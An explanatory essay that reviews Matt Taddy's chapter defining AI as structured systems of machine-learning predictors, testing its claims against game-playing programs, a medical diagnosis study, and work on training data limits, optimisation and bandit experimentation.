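# Matt Taddy's "The Technological Elements of Artificial Intelligence"

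## What the chapter is and how it defines artificial intelligence

*The Technological Elements of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a chapter in which the econometrician Matt Taddy explains to other economists what the artificial intelligence (AI) of the late 2010s consisted of. His central claim is that AI is different from machine learning. Machine learning is a family of methods that automatically fit a model to data so that it predicts new cases well. AI, in Taddy's sense, is a larger system that combines many such predictors to do a job that only people could do before. Economists were then trying to forecast AI's effect on productivity, and Taddy offers his definitions to clarify what they were forecasting and how much data the technology needs.

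### Origin

The chapter is from the proceedings of a conference that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. It was the bureau's first conference on the economics of AI. The invitation, which the organisers Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb quote in their *Introduction* to the volume, compared the moment to 1995, when the internet was about to transform whole industries. The invitation proposed that 30 leading economists set the research agenda for the next 20 years.

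The program for NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists Taddy not as a presenter but as the discussant of a talk on market design by Paul Milgrom and Steven Tadelis. Their slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* (2017), cover topics including the role of machine learning in a large US government auction, personalised search and bidding for online advertising. Taddy's chapter is a primer on the technology and includes little of this material. Agrawal and colleagues mention that some discussants went well beyond their assigned papers, and that the volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), also includes a few papers that nobody had presented. Its contents list Taddy's chapter as chapter 2 and Milgrom and Tadelis's as chapter 23, with no printed comment on the latter.

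Taddy (2018), *The Technological Elements of Artificial Intelligence*, first came out as an NBER working paper in February 2018. The econometrician Francis Diebold shared it on his blog that month in *Neural Nets, ML and AI* (2018), calling it "packed with insight". The book containing the chapter followed in May 2019. The opening sections of the two versions are nearly identical, so the chapter is best read as a view of the field from early 2018.

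Taddy wrote the chapter while working in both academia and industry. According to his CV of January 2018, he taught at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business from 2008 to 2018, joined Microsoft Research in 2016, ran economics and data science for Microsoft's business AI group in 2017, and became a vice president of Amazon in 2018. The chapter's examples are accordingly commercial (customer support, retail prices, advertisements), and Taddy notes that Microsoft's name for a complete AI solution was a "System of Intelligence". He adapted the material from a textbook he was writing, *Business Data Science*, which McGraw-Hill published in August 2019. McGraw Hill's contents list gives "Artificial Intelligence" as the book's tenth and last chapter, while the tenth and last chapter of his later textbook, *Modern Business Analytics* (2022), is titled "Deep Learning".

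### Prediction and how to test it

In this literature, prediction can concern the past or present as well as the future. Agrawal and colleagues describe it as using information you have to fill in information you do not have. For example, a program that takes an X-ray image and reports whether a bone is broken is making a prediction, even though any break has already happened.

Statisticians have used much the same models for inference, where the goal is to understand the parameters. In a regression of house prices on floor area, number of rooms and distance to the nearest station, a statistician doing inference wants to know whether distance to the station really lowers the price, and by how much. A machine learning engineer wants to know how close the model will come to the price of the next house. Taddy argues that prediction is easier than inference. For instance, floor area and number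 of rooms rise together, so two models can give them quite different coefficients and still predict equally well. He calls practitioners' fitted models black boxes and advises against reading structural meaning into their parameters. In his account, focusing on prediction let the field move quickly to larger and messier data, and to software that needs little tuning by hand.

The narrower aim also has a simple test, out-of-sample validation, which judges a model only on data not used to fit it. This guards against overfitting: a model with enough parameters can reproduce the random noise in its training data and then fail on new cases. In the usual version, the engineer splits the data into K equal parts, or folds, and fits the model K times, leaving out a different fold each time. The engineer then averages the errors on the folds left out.

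Suppose we use five-fold cross-validation to choose a model that sorts 1,000 emails into spam and ordinary mail. Each round fits the model to 800 emails and tests it on the other 200, so after five rounds every email has been used once for testing. Say a very flexible model gets 1% of emails wrong in the data used for fitting but 12% in the folds left out, while a simpler model gets 6% and 7% wrong. We choose the simpler model because it makes fewer errors on the left-out emails, and we don't need a theory of why it does better. Taddy sees this as a large part of what made machine learning easy to automate. Validation gives a clear target, so software can also search for the best model, and engineers no longer have to adapt each model to each data set.

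The test's 7% error rate holds for emails like the 1,000 in the sample, but it may mean little once spammers change their methods. Taddy writes that machine learning is "basically limited to predicting a future that looks mostly like the past", and this is one of his reasons for refusing to call it AI.

### Deep neural networks

The predictors that Taddy has chiefly in mind are deep neural networks. Their basic unit, the node, does very little arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

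output = max(0, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)

Here the z's are the inputs and the w's are the weights. Other formulas for a node exist, but this one was by far the most common when Taddy wrote.

A small network can compute the distance between two numbers, which no single weighted sum can do. In this example, the inputs are 2 and 5, and each of two nodes outputs its weighted sum, or 0 if that sum is negative. Node A has the weights 1 and −1, so its sum is 2 − 5 = −3 and its output is 0. Node B has the weights −1 and 1, so its sum is −2 + 5 = 3 and its output is 3. A final node adds the two outputs and gives 3. If the inputs are swapped, A outputs 3, B outputs 0, and the total is still 3. Without the cut-off at zero, the two sums would always cancel. In a real network, a fitting procedure called stochastic gradient descent finds the weights through many small corrections, each computed from a small sample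 of the data.

Nodes that take different weighted sums of the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network with many layers is deep. Taddy recounts that researchers in the 1990s tended to build wide networks instead, often with a single layer of many nodes between input and output. Such a network can approximate any function in principle, but fitting it takes an enormous amount of data. Adding layers turned out to be more efficient. Deep networks entered the mainstream in 2012, when one beat the existing results in the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin.

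Taddy stresses that each type of early layer suits only one kind of data. For images, the early layers are convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels using a small grid of weights. For example, a two-by-two grid might have weights of 1 on the left and −1 on the right. On a patch with brightness 9 on the left and 1 on the right, it gives 9 − 1 + 9 − 1 = 16, and on a patch of uniform brightness it gives 0, so it responds to vertical edges. The layer applies the same four weights across the whole picture. Taddy remarks that it would make no sense to apply such a layer to records of what customers bought. For text, the early layers turn words into lists of numbers, for example based on which words tend to occur near one another.

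These early layers shrink the data drastically. The later ones are generic and flexible, and can approximate whatever relationship holds between the condensed data and the outcome. "The key", Taddy writes, is that both are learned jointly. Principal components regression, an older technique, first condenses the inputs without regard to the outcome, then fits a prediction to the condensed version. In a deep network, errors in the final prediction lead to corrections in the early layers as well as the late ones. If the task is to price houses from photographs, the early layers can learn to keep signs of a sagging roof and discard the colour of the sky without anyone telling them to.

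### The definition and its three parts

In the caption of figure 2.1, Taddy defines AI systems as "self-training structures of ML predictors that automate and accelerate human tasks", where ML stands for machine learning. The figure divides such a system into three parts, all of which he calls essential. A version of the figure in his slides, *Econ.AI*, lists what belongs under each part.

| Part | What it contributes | What Taddy lists under it |
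|---|---|---|
| Domain structure | Knowledge of a field's rules, which engineers use to divide a complex problem into prediction tasks | Economic theory or a business framework; structural econometrics; relaxations and heuristics |
| Data generation | An active strategy for supplying the system with useful new data | Reinforcement learning; sensor networks; simulation |
| General purpose machine learning | Predictors that fit many kinds of data with little tuning | Deep neural networks; stochastic gradient descent, out-of-sample validation and graphics processors; video, audio and text |

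Structural econometrics uses economic theory to break a question into equations whose parameters can be estimated from data, which Taddy considers close to the work of designing an AI system. He includes "relaxations and heuristics" because predictors make errors, and a theory that holds only under very exact conditions is too fragile to build on. Reinforcement learning normally means learning from the rewards that follow one's own actions, but Taddy uses the term for all active data collection. He speaks of generating data rather than collecting it because, after starting with a fixed stock of data, the system has to act, observe the results and learn from them, which is also why the definition includes "self-training".

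Taddy separates AI from machine learning because he regards each predictor as a "dumb" tool for recognising patterns. In his view, the ability to do a complicated human job comes from the way people have divided the job and connected the pieces. His main illustration is a program for the video game Ms. Pac-Man that consists of 163 separate learning tasks, and he calls it a common misunderstanding to imagine one big network playing the game. The distinction also affects data requirements. A spam filter needs a set of labelled emails, while an AI system, as he defines it, needs a large initial stock of data and then a continuing stream, much of it from its own operation.

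The definition sets two conditions, one on what a system does (human tasks) and one on how engineers build it (many predictors inside a designed structure). The second condition is unusual. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) gathers definitions from research and policy, and several of them, including the one from the European Commission's expert group on AI, define an AI system by its function, which is to perceive its environment, interpret the data, reason about them and decide on the best action towards a goal. A single network that did all this would meet those definitions, but under Taddy's wording it would count as very good machine learning, no matter how much of a person's job it took over. Taddy wrote his definition for what he calls the "current instance" of AI, which leaves room for earlier and later kinds.

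### Hand-written rules and support logs

Earlier AI relied on rules of logic that programmers wrote by hand, and is now called "good old-fashioned AI". Taddy compares it with the newer kind using the example of a virtual agent that answers customers' questions, such as why a computer will not start. In the older approach, engineers work out all the main problems customers might have and write a dialogue tree with a reply to each thing a customer might say. A rule that looks for the words "won't start" does not help a customer who writes that the screen stays black, unless someone has thought of that phrase too. Taddy objects that the list of possible situations and responses becomes impossibly long.

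The newer approach starts from the company's records of past support conversations, which pair customers' words with human agents' replies. The system uses these records to predict the reply an agent would have given. Nobody has to list the problems in advance or put the records into a special database. Taddy writes that the engineer who installs the system "just needs to start" the fitting routine. Like all prediction from past data, this approach is limited by its records, which include the agents' mistakes and contain nothing about a product that went on sale yesterday.

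The support-log example fits awkwardly with the definition. A few pages earlier, Taddy uses the same kind of product to show why AI needs domain structure. He suggests that someone building a system to talk with customers might map out what customers want and give each type of request its own predictor. The support-log version has no such map, and the network learns the patterns from the conversations by itself. Taddy does not comment on the difference. If the second version works, a network can learn from data at least part of what he assigns to human experts.

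Large language models later tested this at scale. These are deep networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually trained further to carry out tasks. The chapter predates their wide use. The text methods it names are word2vec, which derives a list of numbers for each word from the words that occur near it, and long short-term memory, a type of network for sequences of words or letters.

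## Domain structure: whether experts must divide the problem

Taddy expects domain structure to stay scarce while machine learning becomes cheap. Machine learning, he argues, predicts well only when new cases resemble past ones. A complex job, such as setting all the prices in a shop, involves more than one repeating pattern, so someone who knows the field has to break it into simple prediction tasks. The rules of a board game are explicit, but in business "you need to have a theory as to the rules of the relevant game". Cloud companies already sell basic predictors at low and similar prices, so machine learning may become a commodity, but Taddy writes that the knowledge needed to combine predictors "will not be commoditized".

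In Taddy's retail pricing example, a single network might forecast how a price change affects sales of one product, but the shop also needs to know how it affects sales of its other products. Suppose a shop sells 100 bags of premium coffee a week at $8, and each bag costs it $5. If it cuts the price to $7, it sells 160 bags, and its weekly profit on that coffee rises from $300 to $320. But 40 of the 60 extra bags go to customers who would otherwise have bought the shop's own brand, which earns $2 a bag. The shop loses $80 on those sales and is $60 worse off overall. Economists handle this with a demand system, a set of equations in which the sales of each product depend on the prices of all of them. Taddy suggests using such a system to connect the networks, some of which might model the customers.

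He therefore sees a large role for economists. Economics is the social science closest to business, so companies will often rely on it for the rules of their AI systems. Econometrics will connect those rules to the data those systems use as feedback. He wants the next generation of economists to know how to turn theory into a structure that machine learning can automate.

Several steps in this argument are open to question. Even a predictor that handles only familiar kinds of cases could do a whole job if the job consists of one repeated prediction, such as the best next move in a game. Dividing a problem takes knowledge, but a program might learn a good division from data rather than from a person. If so, that skill could also become easy to obtain.

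### Maluuba's Ms. Pac-Man player

Taddy's main example is work on the game Ms. Pac-Man by Maluuba, a Canadian AI company that Microsoft acquired in 2017. The player moves through a maze, eats pellets for points and avoids four ghosts. Eating a power pellet briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can eat blue ghosts for extra points.

Programs that learn such games usually estimate a value function, which predicts the total future reward after each possible move. In Ms. Pac-Man this total depends on every pellet and ghost, and the game has around 10⁷⁷ states. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) splits the reward by object, with one component for each pellet, ghost, blue ghost and fruit. Each component depends only on Ms. Pac-Man's position and direction and the location of one object, which leaves around 1,000 states.

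To choose a move, the program multiplies each component's values by a weight and adds them up:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Here s is the state of the game, a is a possible move, each numbered Q is one component's value for that move, and the w's are the weights. The program chooses the move with the highest total. In an early version, a pellet had a weight of 10 and a ghost −1,000. Suppose a pellet and a ghost are both to the right. For moving right, the pellet's component gives 0.9 and the ghost's gives 0.05, so the total is 9 − 50 = −41. For moving left, they give 0.4 and 0.001, so the total is 4 − 1 = 3, and Ms. Pac-Man goes left. Rewards count for 1% less with each step of delay, so, as Taddy says, nearby objects have more influence.

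Taddy's figure of 163 components is correct for one maze. MobileSyrup's *A Canadian AI research team has set a new Ms. Pac-Man world record* lists 154 for pellets, four for ghosts, four for blue ghosts and one for fruit, and Microsoft's *Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) Achieving super-human performance on Ms. Pac-Man* gives about 160 per map. But he writes that the engineers gave each cell of the board its own network and added others for the characters, including Ms. Pac-Man. He seems to have merged two layers of the system. The 163 components stand for objects, which don't include Ms. Pac-Man. These components use a separate layer of nearly 1,800 value functions for locations across the game's four maps. A pellet's component uses the value function for the pellet's location, while a ghost's component switches value functions as the ghost moves.

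Taddy is also wrong that each component is a deep neural network. The value functions are lookup tables, which hold a separate number for each combination of position, direction and move, about 14 million in total. According to van Seijen and colleagues, deep networks would have done more harm than good on problems this small. The example supports the idea that a good division makes a hard problem easy, but it doesn't show deep networks working inside such a structure, which is what Taddy uses it to show.

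The researchers built in a good deal of knowledge by hand. Their code located the objects on the screen, so the program didn't have to learn to detect them. They also chose the weights and corrected them when the program played badly. One version reached about 10,000 points and then got worse, because when few pellets remained, the ghost penalties outweighed the value of the pellets and the program failed to finish levels. They rescaled the values for point-scoring objects to between 0 and 1 and changed the ghost weight to −10. But the program did part of the division itself, starting with no pellet components and adding one whenever it found a pellet in a new place.

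The table gives average human scores and the scores of several programs. With a fixed start, every game opens the same way, while a random start starts the program partway through a game a person played. A3C is a standard method that trains a single network.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, from the screen image | 2,168 | 626 |
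| A3C, from object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| Maluuba's system | 25,304 | 23,770 |

Giving A3C the objects' positions barely helped it, so that input does not explain Maluuba's lead. Van Seijen and colleagues isolated the effect of dividing the reward in a smaller experiment, a game of collecting fruit on a ten-by-ten grid. The same network learned much better with ten separate rewards than with one overall reward.

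Taddy reports that the system achieved the highest possible score, 999,990. For that run, the researchers added a component that recorded any sequence of moves that cleared a level without losing a life, then replayed it when the level came up again. This works because the emulated game unfolds the same way each time, and van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the trick does not generalise. Without it, the system scored about 25,000, well above the human average but far below the human record of 266,330.

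### Atari, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Taddy says that people misunderstand AI when they imagine one deep network in place of the human player. But Mnih and colleagues had already trained such a network to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), which Taddy cites elsewhere in the chapter. It outperformed humans on many of the games, but Van Seijen and colleagues report that it scored only 2,311 on Ms. Pac-Man, about 15% of the human average. So the evidence available in 2017 showed that having experts divide the problem helped in some games where a single network did badly, and that many other games needed no such division.

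His second example is AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes "policy networks" that select moves and "value networks" that evaluate positions. A tree search uses both to try out promising sequences of moves and estimate who would win from the resulting positions. AlphaGo had two main networks, although Taddy writes that it broke its game into even more machine learning problems than Maluuba's system did. AlphaGo's division of the problem also contains little that is specific to Go, since suggesting moves, judging positions and looking ahead would make just as much sense in chess.

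AlphaGo Zero, its successor, had even fewer parts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, merged the two networks into one and dropped the hand-designed features. The program trained only on games against itself and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. In a separate comparison on fixed data, merging the networks added about 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games. Part of the gain came from more efficient computation, but the researchers thought it mattered more that both tasks now shaped the same internal representation of the board.

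Silver and colleagues list the human knowledge that remained: the rules and scoring of Go, an input in the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. The tree search also remained, and it raised the final network's rating from 3,055 to 5,185.

Taddy cites AlphaGo Zero and Maluuba's system as evidence that imposing structure turns a hard problem into simple tasks. But AlphaGo Zero's structure is general, and the system became stronger when its designers combined separate networks into one.

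He also argues that AI companies choose games because the rules are explicit. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. They did not give MuZero, a later DeepMind program, the rules. It learned to predict the rewards, good moves and likely outcomes that would follow from its actions, and used these predictions to plan. In Go, chess and shogi, it matched the superhuman play of a program that had the rules. It also set a record for the average score across 57 Atari games, without a component for each pellet or ghost.

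MuZero weakens the claim that people must supply the rules, but its main Atari results took 20 billion frames of play, and mistakes in a game do no harm. Most businesses cannot learn this way. A shop, for example, cannot replay last winter with different prices. A structure that reduces how much a program must learn is more useful when experience is scarce or mistakes do harm.

### The bitter lesson

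Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, makes the general objection to building in expert knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are ultimately the most effective "by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and general methods overtake the hand-built ones. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* recounts one of his examples, computer chess, in which massive search on special hardware beat programs built on human understanding of the game.

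Sutton accepts that expert knowledge can help in the short term. Maluuba's system fits this pattern. It was far ahead of single networks in 2017, but two years later MuZero did well across the Atari games with a general method. Harm van Seijen, who led the Maluuba project, told Microsoft in 2017 that the project's divide-and-conquer approach could also advance natural language processing. The major advances in that field since then have come from large language models, in which one network learns many language tasks from the same text.

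A company that needs a pricing system next year may still do best to have experts design it. But Taddy predicts that this expertise will not become a commodity even in the long run, and Sutton's argument counts against that prediction.

The objection does not undermine Taddy's view that strong systems often have parts. AlphaGo Zero needs its search, and MuZero combines search with several learned functions. But the game-playing programs give much less support to the separate claim that experts in the field must design those parts.

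### One language model with and without expert structure

In a more recent test, from medicine, researchers at Microsoft gave the same language models the same cases with and without a structure that physicians had helped design. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The model under test gets a summary of two or three sentences and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, which has the full case file, supplies the findings, and a third grades the diagnosis.

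The structured system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the likeliest diseases, another picks tests that would distinguish between them, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks for errors. They debate before each step.

Nori and colleagues report these results for o3, a 2025 model from OpenAI:

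| Set-up | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The structure clearly helped. The most accurate version made about a third fewer errors than o3 alone, and the cheaper one cut costs by about 70% with no loss of accuracy. Across models from several companies, accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points. The gain for o3 was smaller, which may mean that stronger models need less help, although one model is weak evidence for this.

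It is harder to say how much of the gain came from medical expertise. The system also combines several answers to the same case, which requires no medical knowledge, and a designated critic could be useful in any field. The savings may also have come from telling the system to consider cost, since MAI-DxO has a role devoted to it and the instructions for o3 alone did not mention it. A fairer evaluation of the panel would also tell o3 alone to avoid unnecessary tests.

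The results for o3 alone are just as relevant, because o3 divided the work itself. Its short prompt was to ask questions and order tests until it could reach a diagnosis. It had no list of steps or assigned roles, so it had to decide what to find out, in what order and when to stop. It still got almost four in five cases right. In Taddy's account, experts break up the problem because each predictor is too simple to handle the whole. Here one general model could handle the whole problem, and the expert design made diagnosis cheaper and somewhat more accurate.

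The comparison with doctors is less informative on this question. The physicians in the 2025 study averaged 20%, but Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that there were only 21 of them and that they could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. Most of MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians also came from the underlying model, since o3 alone was right in 78.6% of cases. OpenAI's o1, another general model working without such a panel, consistently outperformed physicians on diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases, in a study summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

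### What experts still supply

A defender of Taddy can reply that experts remain essential even when they no longer divide the problem, because someone has to set the goal, supply the context and check the results. The medical study supports this, because without physicians' work nobody could have known whether its panel of simulated doctors was any good. Physicians wrote the rules for what information the model could get from each question or test. They also wrote the grading scale, which counts a diagnosis as correct if any error in it would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. They reviewed 508 of the answers that the models under test could receive and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate. To check the automated grader, they graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with it on five.

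This is a reasonable defence of experts, but it changes the claim. Taddy predicts that people who can "break complex human business problems into ML-solvable components" will succeed. Saying what counts as a good diagnosis is a different skill, and may require fewer people or different people.

The prediction about commodities is also too broad. Much medical knowledge is in textbooks and journals, and a company that pays for a language model gets a good deal of it without hiring a physician. The same should be true of the standard economics of demand. In the coffee example, the shop's owner could probably learn from a general model that a discount on one brand takes sales from another. But the model would not have information about the shop's costs, its agreements with suppliers or whether the owner would accept lower profits to keep regular customers, unless someone supplied it.

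Past sales records can also mislead. If a shop discounts ice cream only in cold weeks, its records will show low prices together with low sales, and a simple predictor may predict that discounts reduce sales. An economist would account for the weather or try different prices in similar weeks. A language model may suggest the same, since this is a standard problem in econometrics, but it still needs to find out how the shop chose its prices. Such private knowledge is more likely to stay scarce than the economic theory Taddy expected his readers to contribute.

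## How the parts learn: gradient descent and experimentation

Each part of an AI system has to learn from data, no matter who divided up the problem. In Taddy's account, stochastic gradient descent fits each deep network to the data at hand, and the system then tries out actions to obtain more data.

### Gradient descent

Fitting starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the actual outcomes. For a model of house prices, it might be the sum of the squared errors over all the houses in the data. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the slopes and repeats:

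Ωₜ₊₁ = Ωₜ − Cₜ∇L(Ωₜ)

Here Ω stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and C sets the size of each step.

Take a model with one weight, w, and the loss 5(w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. The slope is 10(w − 3), so at w = 0 it is −30. With a step size of 0.02, w moves to 0 − 0.02 × (−30) = 0.6. The slope there is −24, so the next step takes w to 1.08. The steps get shorter as w approaches 3.

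Neural networks learn through gradient descent, which changes the weights using a gradient that back-propagation calculates. Back-propagation applies the chain rule from calculus, working backwards from the final error through the layers. Taddy says it is not quite correct to claim, as people often do, that networks learn through back-propagation, because it only calculates the gradient.

Newton's method, a faster relative of gradient descent, sets C equal to the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change. Taddy mistakenly writes that it sets C equal to the matrix itself. In the example the second derivative is 10, so Newton's method divides the slope by 10 and moves w from 0 to exactly 3 in one step. Multiplying by 10 instead would send w to 300. Taddy repeats the error a few pages later, where he writes that practitioners choose each weight's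 step size to approximate its second derivative. That would make steps longer where the slope changes quickly, when they should be shorter.

### Small batches

Ordinary gradient descent goes through all the data before every step. The stochastic version replaces the full gradient with an estimate from a small random batch, B:

Ωₜ₊₁ = Ωₜ − Cₜ∇L_B(Ωₜ)

Suppose there are 1,000,000 observations and each batch has 100. A step that uses all the observations then takes as much computation as 10,000 batch steps. The batch gradient is noisier, but its standard error is only 100 times larger, because the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Batch gradients are also right on average, so their errors tend to cancel over many steps. For the same computation, 10,000 noisy updates to the weights are therefore usually better than one more precise update.

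The method is still standard at a much larger scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it trained a language model on 45 trillion tokens, which are words, pieces of words or parts of images. Each batch held 100.6 million tokens, so the run took about 447,000 steps. Full gradient descent would have used the same computation for a single step. DeepSeek trained some of the weights with AdamW, a variant of the ADAM algorithm that Taddy names. It trained most of them with a newer algorithm, Muon, which it credits in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) with faster convergence and more stable training.

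### Computation or data

Taddy explains that small batches are preferred because computation is "the binding constraint" in many machine learning applications. Data in these applications, he writes, is "practically unlimited" and keeps growing while the system runs, but the amount of computation available is fixed. That computation is better used to go through more data than to make each step exact. Statisticians and economists, by contrast, usually see a lack of data as the limit on their estimates.

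This is still a fair description of a busy website, where new clicks arrive all day, but it fits the largest language models less well. In *Will we run out of data* (2024), the research group Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of public human-written text. Silicon Canals reports that the stock is about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition, and that developers could use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if recent trends continue. The amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) state the reverse of Taddy's claim: "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck."

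That may not describe every developer. DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens are only 15% of Epoch AI's estimate of the total stock, and some of them represent images. But three more doublings would exceed that stock, and Lovelace and colleagues note that the shortage is already worse in areas such as mathematics, code and less common languages. Computation remains expensive, so data and computation are now both constraints. The assumption that good new data is practically unlimited no longer holds for these models.

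### Does faster training mean better predictions?

Developers who run short of text can train on the same text more than once. This affects another of Taddy's claims, that faster convergence means "by definition" that a model generalises better to unseen data. He concludes that engineers can "just focus on convergence speed".

The claim makes sense for a stream of new data, because the model has not been trained on any of the cases in a new batch. Its error on that batch before the update is therefore an out-of-sample test, and if that error falls faster, the model is improving faster on unseen cases. But Taddy's measure of convergence, gradients that approach zero, shows only that small changes to the weights no longer help, so the model may still have reached a poor solution.

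After the first pass over the data, the model has already seen every case. A falling error may then mean that it is memorising the data, and the definition no longer applies.

Taddy cites a theorem by Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, which gives an upper bound and not a definition. The bound applies to the gap between a model's expected error on new cases and its error on the training data. For convex problems, where the loss has a simple bowl shape, the survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) states it as

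(2M²/N) × (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

N is the number of observations, the α's are the step sizes and M limits how steep the loss can be. If M is 1, N is 1,000,000 and each step has size 0.01 and uses one observation, the gap is at most 0.02 after one pass through the data, but the bound rises to 0.2 after ten passes. The guarantee gets weaker the longer the model trains on the same data. It also doesn't ensure good predictions, because it covers only the gap, and an untrained model has no gap but predicts badly.

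*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) provides evidence closer to Taddy's claim. In large image-classification experiments, how well a model generalised after training on reused data depended largely on how fast the same method learned from fresh data. This supports fast optimisation as a goal, but the relevant speed was on fresh data.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how repeating training data affects language models. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters (the weights) for up to 16 passes over the data. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one, so a single repeat does little to undermine Taddy's rule. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a matching single-pass run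 ended with a higher loss on held-out text than that run, meaning the extra training made the model worse at predicting new text.

Lovelace and colleagues tested what happens when developers ignore this. For 250 million tokens of text and a fixed amount of computation, a widely used formula that counts every token as new gave a model with 280 million parameters, trained for 12 passes over the text. Their own formula, which adds a penalty for repetition, gave 700 million parameters and five passes. The second model had a perplexity of 22.90, compared with 25.31 for the first (lower is better). These models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but an engineer who reuses data needs to watch the error on held-out text as well as the speed of training.

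Taddy describes one protection against memorising, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step. His formula switches off individual weights, whereas standard dropout switches off whole nodes.

### Learning from the system's own actions

After training on existing records (a "warm start"), a program that talks with customers learns from its own conversations which replies solve their problems. In this second stage, the program has to choose between the reply that looks best so far and one it has less data on.

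Regret measures how well a program handles that choice. It is the total reward the best possible policy would have earned minus the reward the program earned while learning. If the best advertisement gets clicks from 5% of visitors and another gets 3%, showing the worse one 1,000 times adds about 20 clicks of regret.

Suppose a website can show ad A or ad B. Visitors have clicked A in three of 10 showings (30%) and B in none of two (0%). A greedy rule always shows the ad with the highest click rate so far, so it shows A. A's rate can never fall to zero, so the rule never shows B again, even if B got no clicks only by chance.

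Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, avoids this by tracking uncertainty. It starts by treating every click rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians write as Beta(1,1). Each click adds 1 to the first number, and each showing without a click adds 1 to the second. Ad A therefore has the distribution Beta(4,8), and ad B has Beta(1,3). For each visitor, the program draws one random rate from each distribution and shows the ad with the higher draw.

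As a result, the probability that the program shows an ad equals the probability that the ad is the better one. For any rate x, the probability that B's true rate is above x is (1 − x)³. Averaging this over A's distribution gives (8 × 9 × 10)/(12 × 13 × 14) = 720/2184, or about 0.33, so the program shows B to about a third of visitors. If the next visitor sees B and ignores it, B's share drops to about 24%. If the visitor clicks, it rises to about 59%. The program experiments a lot at first and less as it collects more evidence.

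When there are too many options to try each one, such as all possible prices, Taddy suggests choosing the option with the highest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which an option would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If the best profit so far is $100, a price with an even chance of earning $90 or $120 has an expected improvement of $10, while a price that is certain to earn $105 has an expected improvement of $5, so the first price is the better choice under this rule.

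Taddy's terms can mislead readers who know the field. He describes the popular ε-greedy method as exploring in the neighbourhood of the best-looking option. In the usual version, the algorithm chooses the best-looking option most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks any option at random. He also uses "reinforcement learning" broadly, to include what most researchers would call active learning or experimental design, such as choosing which houses to survey next to make price predictions more accurate.

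Taddy's use of "zero-shot" differs even more from current usage. He applies it to a system that starts without a fixed stock of training data, such as AlphaGo Zero. Researchers now normally use the term for doing a task without having seen examples of it. In DeepSeek's test results, "0-shot" means the prompt contained no worked examples, and "8-shot" means it contained eight.

### Language models and checkable tasks

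Today's language models follow Taddy's sequence quite closely. After the initial training on text, they learn from their own attempts at tasks. A program can check many of these tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing software that has to pass tests.

DeepSeek uses a method in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt's reward is compared with the average. Suppose one of four attempts passes the tests and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. A gradient step then makes the choices in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. If all four fail or all four pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the tasks must be neither too hard nor too easy.

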